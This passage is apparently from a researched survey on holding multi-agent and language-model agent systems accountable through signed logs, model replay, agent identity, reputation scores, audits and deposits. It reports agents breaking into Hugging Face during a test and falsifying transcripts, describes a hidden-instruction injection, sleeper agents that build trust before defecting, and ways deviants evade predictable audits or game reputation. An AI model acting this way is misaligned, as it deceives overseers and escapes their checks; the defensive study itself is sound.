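An empty request to the file server took 0.08 milliseconds without PeerReview and 1.6 with it, and signatures accounted for nearly all of the difference. The added delay matters inside one building but hardly at all over the internet. Under a steady load, a server with two witnesses handled about a third as many requests as it did without PeerReview, because it also had to replay the work of two other servers. When requests came in bursts and the servers delayed their checks until afterwards, they almost reached their original speed, which supports the 2006 argument about quiet periods.

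In the email service, traffic per machine rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second with five witnesses, and a year of logs would have fitted in 125 gigabytes. The streaming test examined incentives by having one of 100 viewers try to receive the video without forwarding it. When it refused outright, the others cut it off. When it forwarded only after a challenge, it still received most of the video but had to send more data than if it had cooperated from the start.

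Traffic is a bigger obstacle in large groups. To be certain of catching every fault, each agent needs as many witnesses as there may be deviants, and the traffic between witnesses grows with the square of their number. If a tenth of the machines might be faulty, the email service could grow to about 130 machines on the home broadband of the time.

A group that accepts a very small risk needs far fewer witnesses. If a share φ of the agents is deviant and the group assigns witnesses at random, an agent's ψ witnesses are all deviant with probability φ^ψ. The chance of this happening to at least one of N agents is 1 − (1 − φ^ψ)^N. For 10,000 agents, of which a tenth are deviant, ten witnesses per agent keep that chance to one in a million, while certainty would take 1,000 per agent. If agents also forward only a random sample of authenticators, the email service could grow beyond 10,000 machines.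 Accuracy is unaffected, since the only risk is that a deviant escapes detection.

### Detection comes after the act

The main objection, which Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge, is that proof comes too late to prevent the harm. PeerReview can detect a fault only after it has affected a correct agent.

How serious this is depends on how quickly the group finds out and what it can still undo. A file system can return to last night's backup if the corrupted data has not spread there too. The experiments ran an audit every ten seconds, so the reservoir's operator could wait a minute before opening the sluice, and by then the witnesses would usually have caught F.

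However, waiting does not guarantee that deviation will be detected before the operator acts. PeerReview guarantees only eventual detection, and a slow network could delay the evidence beyond any fixed wait. The operator could refuse to act while any agent was under suspicion, but then F could keep the sluice shut by staying silent. A masking protocol with seven agents avoids both problems. Logs therefore cannot replace masking for irreversible decisions, though the group can use them afterwards to identify which member to repair.

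### Replaying a language model

PeerReview's proofs depend on replay, so its agents must be deterministic, as in PBFT. Ordinary software can usually be made deterministic with some work. If a program uses random numbers, the log can include the *seed*, the starting value from which the program generates them. The file server needed a 467-line patch to remove other sources of variation.

A language model's output is also partly random, but a log can store the random seed too. Rounding is a harder problem. The graphics processors that run these models may perform the same additions in a different order each time, which changes the last digits of the results and sometimes the next word. PeerReview treats any difference on replay as proof of guilt, so a rounding error could cause a correct agent to be exposed, which would break the system's accuracy guarantee.

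*EigenAI* (2026) restores determinism by controlling the sources of variation, including the order of operations and the choice of processor routines, so that every correct run gives bit-for-bit identical output. Settling a dispute then requires only running the model again and checking whether the two outputs are equal.

*DiFR* (2025) makes replay possible without exact determinism. A verifier runs a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and compares its predictions with the *tokens* (words or word fragments) the agent produced. Rounding noise changes few of the predictions, so larger differences suggest that something else is wrong. For example, a provider may have saved money by storing the model's numbers in only four bits each. Given 300 tokens, the method separated outputs altered in this way from honest ones with an AUC above 0.999, which means it would rank a random altered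 output as more suspicious than a random honest one more than 999 times in 1,000. The method gives strong evidence but not proof. Someone has to choose how suspicious an output must be to count as altered, and a group that checks millions of outputs should expect some false accusations.

In a long computation, a dishonest agent might also invent the intermediate steps after learning which ones a verifier wants to see. *VeriLLM* (2025) prevents this by extending PeerReview's commitments to the model's own calculations. Agents sign a hash covering their intermediate results before the system randomly selects which ones they must reveal.

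Replay also requires the witness to have the program, which is a problem when a company keeps its model secret. *VeriLLM* and *DiFR* compare an agent's work with the verifier's own computation. *IMMACULATE* (2026) instead has the company prove cryptographically, for a few randomly chosen requests, that it ran the computation it claims, so the auditor can check the work without seeing the model.

These methods establish which model ran and on what input, so they would catch an operator who had swapped the model or edited its output. They do not establish that the model behaved well, because the reference copy is the same model. Suppose F is a language model that has read a document with a hidden instruction to report 900. A witness that replays F's log with the same model and document will also get 900 and find no fault. The result would be the same if training had biased the model towards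 keeping the sluice shut. PeerReview uses the reference program to define correct behaviour, which does not work when the reference is the language model whose behaviour is being judged.

The standard has to come from somewhere else. Haeberlen and colleagues discuss a simpler version of this difficulty, in a storage cooperative whose members may declare any contribution. A member that declares zero breaks no rule, so its log will not reveal a fault. If the rules set a minimum, declaring zero becomes a provable fault. Haeberlen and colleagues also suggest that auditors could check a log against written rules without replay. Yumerefendi and Chase's storage service worked this way.

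For language-model agents, the most promising written rules are probably permissions, which state what an agent may do, for whom and until when. If F's permission to operate the sluice expired at noon and F operated it at one o'clock, F committed a breach, whatever model it runs and however it reached the decision. But permissions cover only what somebody thought to write down. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Linked records could show which of the three agents departed from the request. But if the ticket had been in economy class and moderately priced, somebody would still have had to judge whether it was cheap.

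### Whose signature is it?

PeerReview assumes that each agent has its own lasting identity, because otherwise an agent exposed for deviating could return under a new name. Language-model agents often lack such an identity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology was still asking basic questions about this in February 2026, when its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* invited comments on how organisations might identify agents and which existing standards needed adapting.

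NIST's post *Back to the Future*, based partly on the replies, describes two common practices that would ruin a log as evidence. People give agents their own passwords, so the log attributes the agent's actions to the person. Developers also give agents long-lived access keys, which work for anyone who obtains them and so don't prove who used them. The post argues that agents should have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. This would restore PeerReview's assumption about identity. The post also warns against relying on a person to approve every step, because people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) continued NIST's series on identifying agents and controlling their access.

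It is less obvious what the identity should belong to. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) distinguishes a piece of software from one running copy of it, and points out that an agent may create further agents to do parts of its task. The choice affects which agents are excluded. If F is one of ten copies of the same model with the same instructions, excluding only F leaves nine that may have the same fault, while excluding the software also removes nine that may have done nothing wrong.

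Flanagan heard these questions discussed at a San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The programme included a session on tracing what agents do and on whose authority. Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson had proposed such a session in May, arguing in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) that existing logs capture separate events without connecting what the user wanted, who passed the task to whom, what each agent was allowed to do, and what it did. According to its history of the request, the IETF declined it in July, so the work is at an early stage even though the session later took place.

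Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, a draft with no official standing yet, would link these pieces with a shared identifier. It has separate records for conversations with the user, actions, handing authority to another agent, and changes in permission. An auditor could use the permission records to work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment, which would supply part of the missing standard of conduct. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) mentions a narrower proposal, InterSAGE, whose signed records attribute the tokens used in a task to particular agents and to the chain of delegation behind them.

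Better identification reduces privacy. Flanagan worries that services could combine records of an agent's activities and learn what its user was trying to do, such as attend a job interview without an employer finding out. PeerReview had a similar problem because any agent could inspect another's log, and its designers advised keeping private information out of the part that witnesses check. With a language model, the prompt an auditor needs to see often contains the private information. Kühlewind and Birkholz would let agents register only a hash of a conversation and keep the text elsewhere under tighter control.

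### Records the agent cannot rewrite

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, all on a small scale.

A log is evidence against an agent only if that agent cannot rewrite it unnoticed. The agent can still store the log itself. In PeerReview, each agent keeps its own log, but its peers already hold signed hashes of the contents, so any later change would contradict the agent's own signature. Without such commitments, anyone relying on a transcript has to trust the agents that could have edited it.

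Kühlewind and Birkholz likewise hold that an agent's records of itself are useful but cannot settle a dispute for a third party. They propose that a separate service sign the records and enter them in a *transparency log*, which accepts additions but no changes and shows every reader the same history. This serves the same purpose as PeerReview's consistency check, since F could no longer show A and B different histories.

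Protecting a log against rewriting does not help if an entry was false when the agent wrote it. PeerReview therefore requires the other party's signature on every message. For a language-model agent, the equivalent is a record made by the tool or service that received the request. Kühlewind and Birkholz's design includes such records, which show what arrived rather than what the agent reported sending. It also allows for *attestation*, signed evidence of what software was running when an agent or service made a record.

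According to the draft, none of this works if a service refuses to record what it received, or if the operators of every part collude. When an agent runs commands on its own machine, no outside party receives the requests, so the designer has to place an independent recorder between the agent and the machine.

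## The case for reputation scores: judging agents by their record

An accountable log can prove that F sent two different figures, but it shows nothing wrong with G, which applied the right formula to readings from a slipped gauge. A reputation score can still count against G, because scoring only requires somebody who can tell afterwards, at least roughly, how good G's work was. It doesn't require a written rule that G broke or a signed message that proves G was at fault.

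A record also lets the group use evidence that is too weak to act on by itself. G's 425 is unremarkable in any one hour. But if the gauges erred at random, an honest agent's figure would be above the median no more than half the time, so twenty hours in a row above it would happen by chance less than once in a million. The simple score described earlier would not show this pattern, because it counted any figure within 20 of the group's answer as good, but a score that also recorded the direction of each error would.

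The evidence for a reputation score can come from many observers. At present, each agent has to find out for itself which tools fail and which data sources are out of date. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should pool this knowledge, because one agent's report means little until independent observers confirm it.

A score also lets the group respond in proportion to the evidence. If the group excludes C by mistake, it loses all of C's input. If it instead lowers C's weight from 1 to 0.9 after a bad day, it loses very little, and C can regain the weight.

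Groups of language models seem to benefit from reputation information. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposed reputation as a remedy when agents stop cooperating. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, self-interested agents cooperated more when they could publicly praise or criticise one another, and negative reports about repeat offenders reduced the harm those agents did. The paper also warns of false gossip and unfair exclusion.

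### The Beta score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, gave reputation a statistical form that later systems still use. If an agent has r good outcomes and s bad ones on its record, the core of its score is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

This is the estimated probability that the next outcome will be good, for an observer who began with no idea what to expect. The added numbers act as one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a newcomer starts at 0.5, and its first outcome moves it to 0.67 or 0.33 instead of 1 or 0. A partly good outcome adds to both r and s.

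If F behaves well 18 times, its score is 19/20, or 0.95. If it then betrays the group three times in a row, the score falls only to 19/23, or 0.83. F could deviate 18 times before its score returned to a newcomer's 0.5. A long good record therefore protects a deviant as much as it protects an honest agent that has a few mishaps.

The formula is slow because, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) explain, it assumes that each agent has a fixed probability of behaving well. Under that assumption, F's first outcome tells the group as much as its latest. Jøsang and Ismail therefore added a *forgetting factor*, λ, between 0 and 1. Before adding each new outcome, the system multiplies the old totals r and s by λ. Here is F's score with no forgetting and with λ = 0.9:

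| F's record | No forgetting | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 good outcomes | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| then 3 betrayals | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| then 40 good outcomes | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| For comparison: 61 good outcomes, no betrayals | 0.98 | 0.92 |

With forgetting, the score reacts much faster to the betrayals, but forty outcomes later they barely affect it. The score also reflects the equivalent of only about ten outcomes, however long the agent has served, so three honest mishaps would lower C's score as much as three betrayals lower F's. The best setting depends on how quickly agents change, which the designer may not know. Either setting is still somewhat vulnerable to the sleeper agents described in *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which build up trust before they turn on the group.

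### Weighting raters by their own standing

Other agents' reports of outcomes may be false, so Jøsang and Ismail discount each report according to its sender's record. For example, if B has had eight good experiences of A's advice and no bad ones, and A reports ten good dealings with F, their formula counts those ten as four. It gives no weight to a report from an agent that B knows nothing about.

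*EigenTrust*, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, applies this idea to a whole group at once:

1. Each agent subtracts its bad dealings with every other agent from its good ones and treats negative results as zero. It then divides by its total, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. Claiming a thousand good dealings with one friend gives an agent no extra influence.
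2. An agent's standing is the sum of the trust it receives, with each rater's share multiplied by that rater's own standing.
3. Every standing depends on the others, so the system starts from a first guess and repeats the second step until the numbers settle.

A pair of colluders can exploit this. Suppose A, B and C deal honestly with one another, while F and G give all their trust to each other. If all five start with equal standing, F and G keep 40 percent of the total forever, even if nobody else has ever trusted them. Now suppose F has done some useful work, and A, B and C each give it a tenth of their trust. Standing then flows to F and G in every round and never flows back, so the two eventually hold all of it.

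EigenTrust's defence is a set of *pre-trusted* agents, such as the network's founders. In each round, a fixed fraction of all standing goes directly to them. If A is pre-trusted and the fraction is a tenth, F and G end up with 47 percent of the standing instead of all of it. If the fraction is a half, they get 9 percent. The protection comes from the choice of A, and raising the fraction to strengthen it makes the ratings matter less.

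*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) applies similar weights to language models that compete in pairs. The other models judge both answers on a scale from 1 to 10, and each judge's score counts in proportion to its reputation. These scores then help determine the competitors' reputations. This works well if models that answer well also judge well, but a capable agent that wants to mislead the group could build a reputation by answering well and then give dishonest scores as a judge.

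### Praise, slander and false identities

Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings, partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other. The Beta score alone could not correct for the mutual praise, because it adds reports together as if they were independent.

One person can also supply all the praise by inventing customers, which is called a *Sybil attack*. Suppose three honest agents have each reported one bad dealing with F, so its score is 1/5, or 0.2. If F creates twenty false identities and each reports one good dealing, the score rises to 21/25, or 0.84. False identities can also lower another agent's score by reporting bad dealings with it. In 2002, John Douceur found that Sybil attacks are practically always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities.

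EigenTrust limits the damage without checking anyone's identity. False identities get no standing from the pre-trusted agents unless some agent with standing trusts them, so creating more of them achieves nothing by itself. A more direct remedy is an authority that issues certificates. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which each agent has a certificate and signs its records with a matching key. This stops F from forging a report by C, and it can stop F from inventing customers if the authority limits how many certificates one owner can hold. But as Hu and colleagues note, signed data can still be false.

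A report about an agent is harder to fake if it has to refer to an interaction that somebody can check. ERC-8004, a draft standard for agents that use the Ethereum blockchain, includes a registry for feedback about them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this registry in use. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the feedback in such registries seldom rests on interactions that anyone can verify. PeerReview's signed logs would make those interactions verifiable, since they prove that a message passed between two agents, though not that the recipient was right to complain about it.

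### New names and distrust of newcomers

An agent with a bad record can also leave and return under a new name, which is known as *whitewashing*. Under the Beta score, F gains from doing this whenever its score is below the newcomer's 0.5. If agents can change names at will, the group can therefore punish a known deviant effectively only if it treats newcomers almost as badly.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, many players meet at random, decide whether to cooperate, occasionally make mistakes, and can change their names at will. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players until they have built a good record. A player that cheats and changes its name then has to start over as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement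 produces significantly more cooperation. Honest newcomers therefore have to accept poor treatment because some newcomers might be dishonest.

They discuss two ways to avoid it. An entry fee lets the group trust newcomers immediately but keeps out people who would gain too little to justify paying it. The alternative is a free pseudonym that each person can get only once. Cryptography can keep the pseudonym separate from the person's real name, but somebody still has to check that nobody gets two.

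Cairn, the reputation system that Chard and colleagues built, applies a mild form of distrust to newcomers. It gives a newcomer a score of 0.5 with zero confidence and leaves it out of recommendations until there is enough evidence, which takes two fresh ratings at full weight. This is a small burden on an honest newcomer, but a deviant that returns as a newcomer can be recommended again almost immediately if two friends rate it.

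### What the score belongs to

These defences assume that a name keeps referring to the same agent. The owner of a language-model agent can replace the model, rewrite its instructions or connect it to different tools while the name, key and score stay the same. Hu and colleagues point out that even without such changes, the reliability of these agents varies with the prompt, the context and the task, so a good record in translation may be weak evidence of the same agent's skill at arithmetic.

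Suppose F earned its 0.95 with one model and its owner then installs a cheaper one. If the score belongs to the exact combination of model, instructions and tools, every update resets it to 0.5, so an owner who fixes a security hole has to rebuild the agent's reputation from the start. If the score belongs to the owner, it survives updates but covers agents that may have little in common. A reasonable compromise may be to keep the old record after an update but discount it sharply, as if a long time had passed. The group would need to know about the update, which a dishonest owner would have reason to hide.

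Copying causes a different problem. If a hundred copies of F inherit its score, the collective trusts a hundred agents on the strength of one record, and they are likely to make the same mistakes. If the copies all start with no score, the collective ignores what it has learned from F's record. Zhang and colleagues treat all agents that run the same model as a *clone group* and limit that group's total influence. This reduces the weight of shared errors, and of false identities that share a model. It relies on an accurate registry of which model each agent runs, and a deviant owner could get round the limit by using several models.

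### Ratings from agents that used the service

An agent that uses Cairn can look up a tool, data source or other agent before dealing with it, and rate it from 0 to 1 afterwards. The system calculates a Beta score in which the weight of a rating halves every three days, then moves the score towards 0.5 if it rests on little evidence. One completely bad rating lowers a newcomer's score only to 0.458. Eighteen fresh good ratings give an agent a score of 0.89, which falls to 0.61 after nine days without any more.

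Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in 100 runs of a simulation that used scripted agents, not language models. Some agents always gave wrong answers. Slanderers rated every peer zero. Members of a clique praised one another and rated everyone else zero. Camouflaged agents answered correctly for a while before they began to misbehave.

When the simulation assigned work at random, the scores almost perfectly identified the agents that always answered wrongly. Their F1, which combines the share of deviants caught with the share of accusations that are correct, was 1.00. It was 0.94 when agents preferred peers with high scores but still sometimes used the others. When agents refused to deal with anyone whose score was below 0.5 or rested on too little evidence, F1 dropped to 0.07. Low scorers got no work, so the evidence against them stopped growing and then faded. A group that wants to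 use scores to exclude agents would therefore have to keep giving suspects some work, preferably work where an error does no harm.

The system detected 95 percent of the camouflaged agents within the simulated period and the rest in longer runs. Slanderers caused almost no false accusations while they were a minority, but as they approached half the group, nearly all the honest agents were accused. The system could tolerate collusion only up to a similar limit. Pooling ratings thus has its own fault bound, which depends on the number of dishonest raters, who need not be the agents that do bad work.

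Honest raters in the simulation always knew whether the answer they had received was right. Cairn's users may not know, and its automatic ratings come from a small language model that reads an excerpt of the result. The model can recognise an error message or an attempt to give it instructions, but it is unlikely to notice that a plausible number is out of date.

Chard and colleagues also had a language model rate three comments from each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social platform for agents. The ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' upvotes (r = 0.03), so popularity would be a poor substitute for them. A second language model mostly agreed with the first (r = 0.85), but less so on comments of middling quality. This agreement shows that the ratings are fairly consistent but not that they are right, since two language models may well make the same mistakes. Cairn relies on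 such ratings, so its records won't reveal bad work that the raters fail to recognise.

### Credit from a judge

When a group produces one joint answer, a reputation system must also decide which members deserve the credit or blame. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to grade each joint answer from −1 to 1 and estimate each agent's contribution from the transcript. The system then multiplied the agent's credibility by 1 + η × contribution × grade, where η is the learning rate. A coordinating model received the credibility scores when it combined the agents' answers.

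The main experiments used groups of five small models, three of them instructed to introduce subtle errors. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, credibility scores raised the accuracy of groups running Qwen2.5 from 65 to 75.5 percent. Groups running Llama 3.2 improved from 23 to 43 percent when the agents were also arranged in a chain ordered by credibility. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy with credibility scores stayed near 31 percent whether the group contained one deviant or four, while the other methods never exceeded 24 percent.

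These results suggest that judging agents by their record can protect a group even when most of its members are deviant, which no vote can guarantee. But a majority vote did better than credibility scores on GSM8K. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to the judge's errors in deciding who had contributed what. The deviants also sometimes switched to the correct answer, so the group faced less opposition than the number of deviants implies.

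The method depends almost entirely on the judge. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 as the judge, Qwen2.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54 percent. On programming tasks, GPT-4o mini often rewarded code that did not work, even though it had a reference solution and tests. Single agents solved 32 percent of those tasks before any discussion, while the groups with credibility scores solved 12 to 16 percent. A stronger judge would help, but Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that it might then be better to have the stronger model do the task.

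### Trust from questions with known answers

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) set trust levels between agents without using a judge. They first measured how much harm one agent could do. Groups of six language models discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, and one member was told to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer and rebut the others. On questions that the group got right without the attacker, they counted how often honest agents switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

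On average across six models, this happened in 33 percent of cases when every agent could hear every other. In a star-shaped network, it happened in 65 percent of cases when the attacker was at the centre, where the others could hear only the attacker, and in 24 percent when the attacker was at one of the points. The attacker was persistent and persuasive but no more capable than the other agents.

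The Friedkin–Johnsen model of human opinion fitted these discussions closely. In each round, an agent's new view is a weighted average of its original view, its current view and its neighbours' views, with more weight on the neighbours it trusts more. If the honest agents give no weight to their original views, one agent that never changes its view eventually wins over everyone it can reach, even if they trust it only slightly.

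Trust matters more if the honest agents have some attachment to their original views. Suppose each of five honest agents forms its opinion 20 percent from its own original view and 80 percent from what it hears from the group. If the attacker has a fifth of everybody's trust, the model's formula gives it 54 percent of the influence on the group's average opinion. Cutting its trust to a twentieth reduces that to 31 percent, of which 17 points are its own opinion, counted as one of six. Reputation can redirect attention only when agents have someone else to listen to. An attacker at the centre of a star network has 83 percent of the influence whatever the trust weights, because the others hear only from it.

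Abedini and colleagues defend against bad agents by lowering their trust weights. The system's owner occasionally tests the agents on questions whose answers it knows, and sets each agent's weight according to how well it does. The researchers report that this made attacks much less successful while still letting the agents cooperate, even when the attackers adapted.

Known answers are a much firmer basis for scoring agents than a judge's opinion, but the owner needs test questions that resemble the real work. An agent that could recognise those questions could answer them correctly and mislead the group on everything else. The defence also requires a central owner, as the researchers acknowledge, although their theory concerns open networks that have none. Without the test questions, the owner has no basis for changing the weights. It could still add honest agents or make each one more stubborn,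 but extra agents cost money and stubborn ones find it harder to agree.

### Scores without known answers

Zhang and colleagues argue that older reputation methods do not transfer to debates between language models, because only the group's answer is visible, not what each agent contributed to it. Their system, MiniRep, estimates the quality of each agent's proposal without knowing the correct answer. It measures how far the proposals agree, counting clones as one source, and uses a small language model to judge whether each proposal looks right. A separate classifier checks for signs of manipulation. MiniRep then updates each agent's record and also adjusts its weight in the current task, so an agent with an excellent history can still lose influence immediately.

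The researchers tested MiniRep on groups of ten agents, three of them deviant. They compared ways of combining the same stored answers, so the agents did not debate. On difficult mathematics problems, MiniRep averaged 62.0 percent under attack, compared with 54.4 percent for the best alternative, the Beta score. On programming tasks, its lead over EigenTrust was only 0.2 points.

MiniRep's lead on the mathematics problems was almost the same without any attack, at 66.8 percent compared with 59.3 percent for a majority vote. Most of its advantage seems to come from picking better answers rather than from resisting deviants. That is still useful, but it depends on both the agreement among the agents and the small model's judgement being good guides to the truth. If most of the group makes the same mistake and the small model misses it, an agent with the right answer loses reputation for giving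 it.

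## The case for audit and penalties: making deviation not worth it

Reputation scores require some judgement of each piece of work, and PeerReview's witnesses replay every entry in an agent's log. An audit takes less effort because the group checks only some of the work, but it misses any deviation in the rest. Audits can still work because the group doesn't need to catch every deviation. If F expects to lose more by misreporting than it gains, it has no reason to misreport, even if it would probably go undetected in any given hour.

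This reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more benefit from it than from other uses of their time and resources. On this view, offenders may have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different gains and losses. The group can therefore influence F without knowing why F wants the sluice shut, if it can change what F stands to lose.

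### How often the group has to check

Suppose F gains g each time it misreports. The group audits F with probability p, an audit finds the deviation with probability d, and a conviction costs F a total of L, including any gain that the group takes back. F's expected loss is p × d × L, so deviation does not pay when

p · d · L ≥ g.

If g is 10, L is 200 and d is 0.5, the group has to audit F at least 10 percent of the time. At that rate, F has a 5 percent chance of conviction each time it misreports. On average it would misreport 20 times before a conviction, and 20 gains of 10 equal the loss of 200. Auditing all seven agents at this rate takes about 17 audits a day instead of 168. But if L is only 20, F breaks even under constant auditing, and any less auditing makes misreporting profitable.

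By the formula, the group can audit less if it raises L. With L at 20,000, it would need to audit F only once in 1,000 hours. Becker showed that if offenders care only about their average outcome, the cheapest policy is to convict very few of them and punish those few very severely, because catching offenders costs money. But he also cited evidence from judges and crime statistics suggesting that the likelihood of conviction deters people more than the severity of the punishment, and noted that juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very harsh.

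A more basic limit on penalizing agents is that neither an agent nor its owner can lose more than it has. Rare audits also leave the group exposed if the threat of a penalty doesn't deter an agent. At one audit in 1,000 hours, F could misreport for about twelve weeks, on average, before the group convicted it.

Penalties also differ in how much society loses by imposing them. Becker points out that a fine causes society almost no loss, because someone else receives the money, whereas prison is a loss to both the offender and the public. Among agents, confiscating a deposit is like a fine, while exclusion also deprives the group of any useful work the agent would have done.

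### Inspection games

The condition above treats p as fixed, but auditors can also change their behaviour. Game theorists study this in *inspection games*, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone else obeys a rule. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives the example of ticket checks on public transport.

Suppose a ticket costs 3 euros, the fine is 60, and checking one passenger costs the company 1.50. If the company checked everybody, everybody would pay, and it could save money by checking nobody. But then nobody would pay, and checking would become profitable. The only stable outcome is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which both sides choose at random and neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

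In this equilibrium, the company checks 5 percent of passengers (3/60), so a passenger pays 3 euros on average with or without a ticket. 2.5 percent of passengers travel without a ticket (1.50/60), which is just enough for the fines to cover the cost of the checks. This share rises with the cost of a check and falls with the size of the fine, but does not depend on the fare.

The checks have to be unpredictable. In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests one reason was that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could do their job. If the reservoir group audits F every day at noon, the average audit rate is about 4 percent, but F faces certain inspection at noon and none for the rest of the day, so it can report honestly at noon and misreport at other times.

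Some dodging persists in the equilibrium because the company would stop checking if everyone paid. The company can prevent this by committing to an inspection policy in advance, which *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) calls *inspector leadership*. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows that if an inspector commits to the same random schedule it would have used anyway, the other side obeys the rule as long as inspections remain. Commitment therefore improves compliance without extra inspections.

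In the ticket example, the company would earn the same as before, because the extra fares would equal the lost fines. Commitment is more valuable where a violation does serious harm, as a false reading at the reservoir might. A group of agents can commit itself fairly easily by having software draw the audits at random, as long as no member can predict or change the draw. The group should also avoid a fixed daily quota. If it allows three audits a day and F sees the third one finish at two o'clock, F can misreport until midnight without being audited. With a separate draw every hour, F could not use earlier audits to predict the next one.

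False accusations weaken deterrence because they penalise honest agents too. If an audit wrongly convicts an honest agent with probability a, the incentive to be honest depends on d − a, and the condition becomes p · (d − a) · L ≥ g. In the example with L at 200, a 10 percent chance of wrongful conviction raises the necessary audit rate from 10 to 12.5 percent. Each honest agent then loses an average of 2.5 an hour, a quarter of what F would gain from a lie. Avenhaus shows in a model of arms control that inspectors can secure full compliance despite false alarms, but only if they announce their policy credibly.

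### Agents that follow the rules when it pays

Masking protocols count every departure from the rules as a fault and assume a limit on the number of faults. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) argues that this limit is unrealistic when the machines belong to different owners, because every owner may gain by shirking. Its BAR model has three kinds of agent. *Byzantine* agents may do anything, *altruistic* agents follow the protocol regardless of their own interests, and *rational* agents deviate only if they benefit.

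The aim is a protocol that rational agents have no reason to abandon as long as the others follow it. With such a protocol, only Byzantine agents count towards f, and any number of the others can be self-interested. Aiyer and colleagues used this principle to build a backup service whose members store copies of one another's files.

Some violations leave a proof of guilt. For example, a member may sign a promise to store a file and later return the wrong data under its signature. Silence and delay are harder to prove, so the protocol makes them unprofitable without requiring anyone to judge who was at fault:

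- If B owes A a message, A ignores B until the message arrives. B then risks being unable to gather a quorum when its own turn comes to propose something.
- A member may be tempted to save bandwidth by falsely claiming that a proposal never arrived. The protocol makes that claim at least as long as the proposal, so the lie saves nothing.
- A member whose messages come too early or too late has to send an extra message as a "penance", which costs more than it could expect to gain from bad timing.

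Accounting for self-interest also means the group needs one more agent. The backup service needs 3f + 2 members instead of 3f + 1, because a member whose proposal has stalled could benefit from obstructing the steps that settle it. The protocol excludes that member from those steps, so another member must take its place. The reservoir group would need eight agents to handle two Byzantine ones. The prototype processed about 15 requests a second and could back up 100 megabytes to ten machines in under four minutes, with the data recoverable even if three machines failed.

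These guarantees depend on several assumptions. The designer must know what rational agents want, and membership must be valuable enough that they won't risk losing it. A trusted authority must control who joins and tie each identity to a real owner. Rational agents must not collude, and any that do count as Byzantine. The protocol therefore tolerates any number of selfish agents acting separately, but only f acting together.

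### Deposits that a deviant can lose

A penalty works only if somebody can collect it. In *proof-of-stake* networks such as Ethereum, participants lock up some of the network's currency as a deposit. They vote on which transactions to accept, and each vote counts in proportion to the participant's deposit. If a participant signs conflicting votes, the network can confiscate its deposit, a penalty known as *slashing*.

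Without slashing, an attack can be cheap. Suppose an attacker needs voting power worth 50 million dollars for one hour, and money earns 5 percent a year. If the attacker can sell its holding at full value afterwards, it loses about 285 dollars in interest. With slashing, it could lose the 50 million.

Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, examined when a network can make contradictory decisions expensive for the attacker without harming honest participants. It needs proof of who was responsible, the honest participants have to receive that proof before the attacker withdraws its money, and they must then agree on whom to penalise. Whether this is possible depends on the network and on the attacker's share of the voting power:

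| Honest participants | Message delays | Share at which the guarantee fails |
|---|---|---|
| May go offline | Known limit | One half |
| Always online | No known limit | One third |
| Always online | Known limit | Two thirds |

In the first two cases, penalties add nothing to ordinary masking, because an attacker too small to escape punishment is also too small to cause a contradiction.

If honest participants may go offline, half the participants can pretend never to have heard from the other half and build a conflicting record, which they publish later. A newcomer cannot tell which half was honest, so any rule that punished the attackers could equally punish their victims. If delays have no known limit, an attacker can give different answers to two groups that cannot yet reach each other, then sell its holding before the groups compare the answers. Ethereum therefore makes participants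 wait a long time before withdrawing a deposit.

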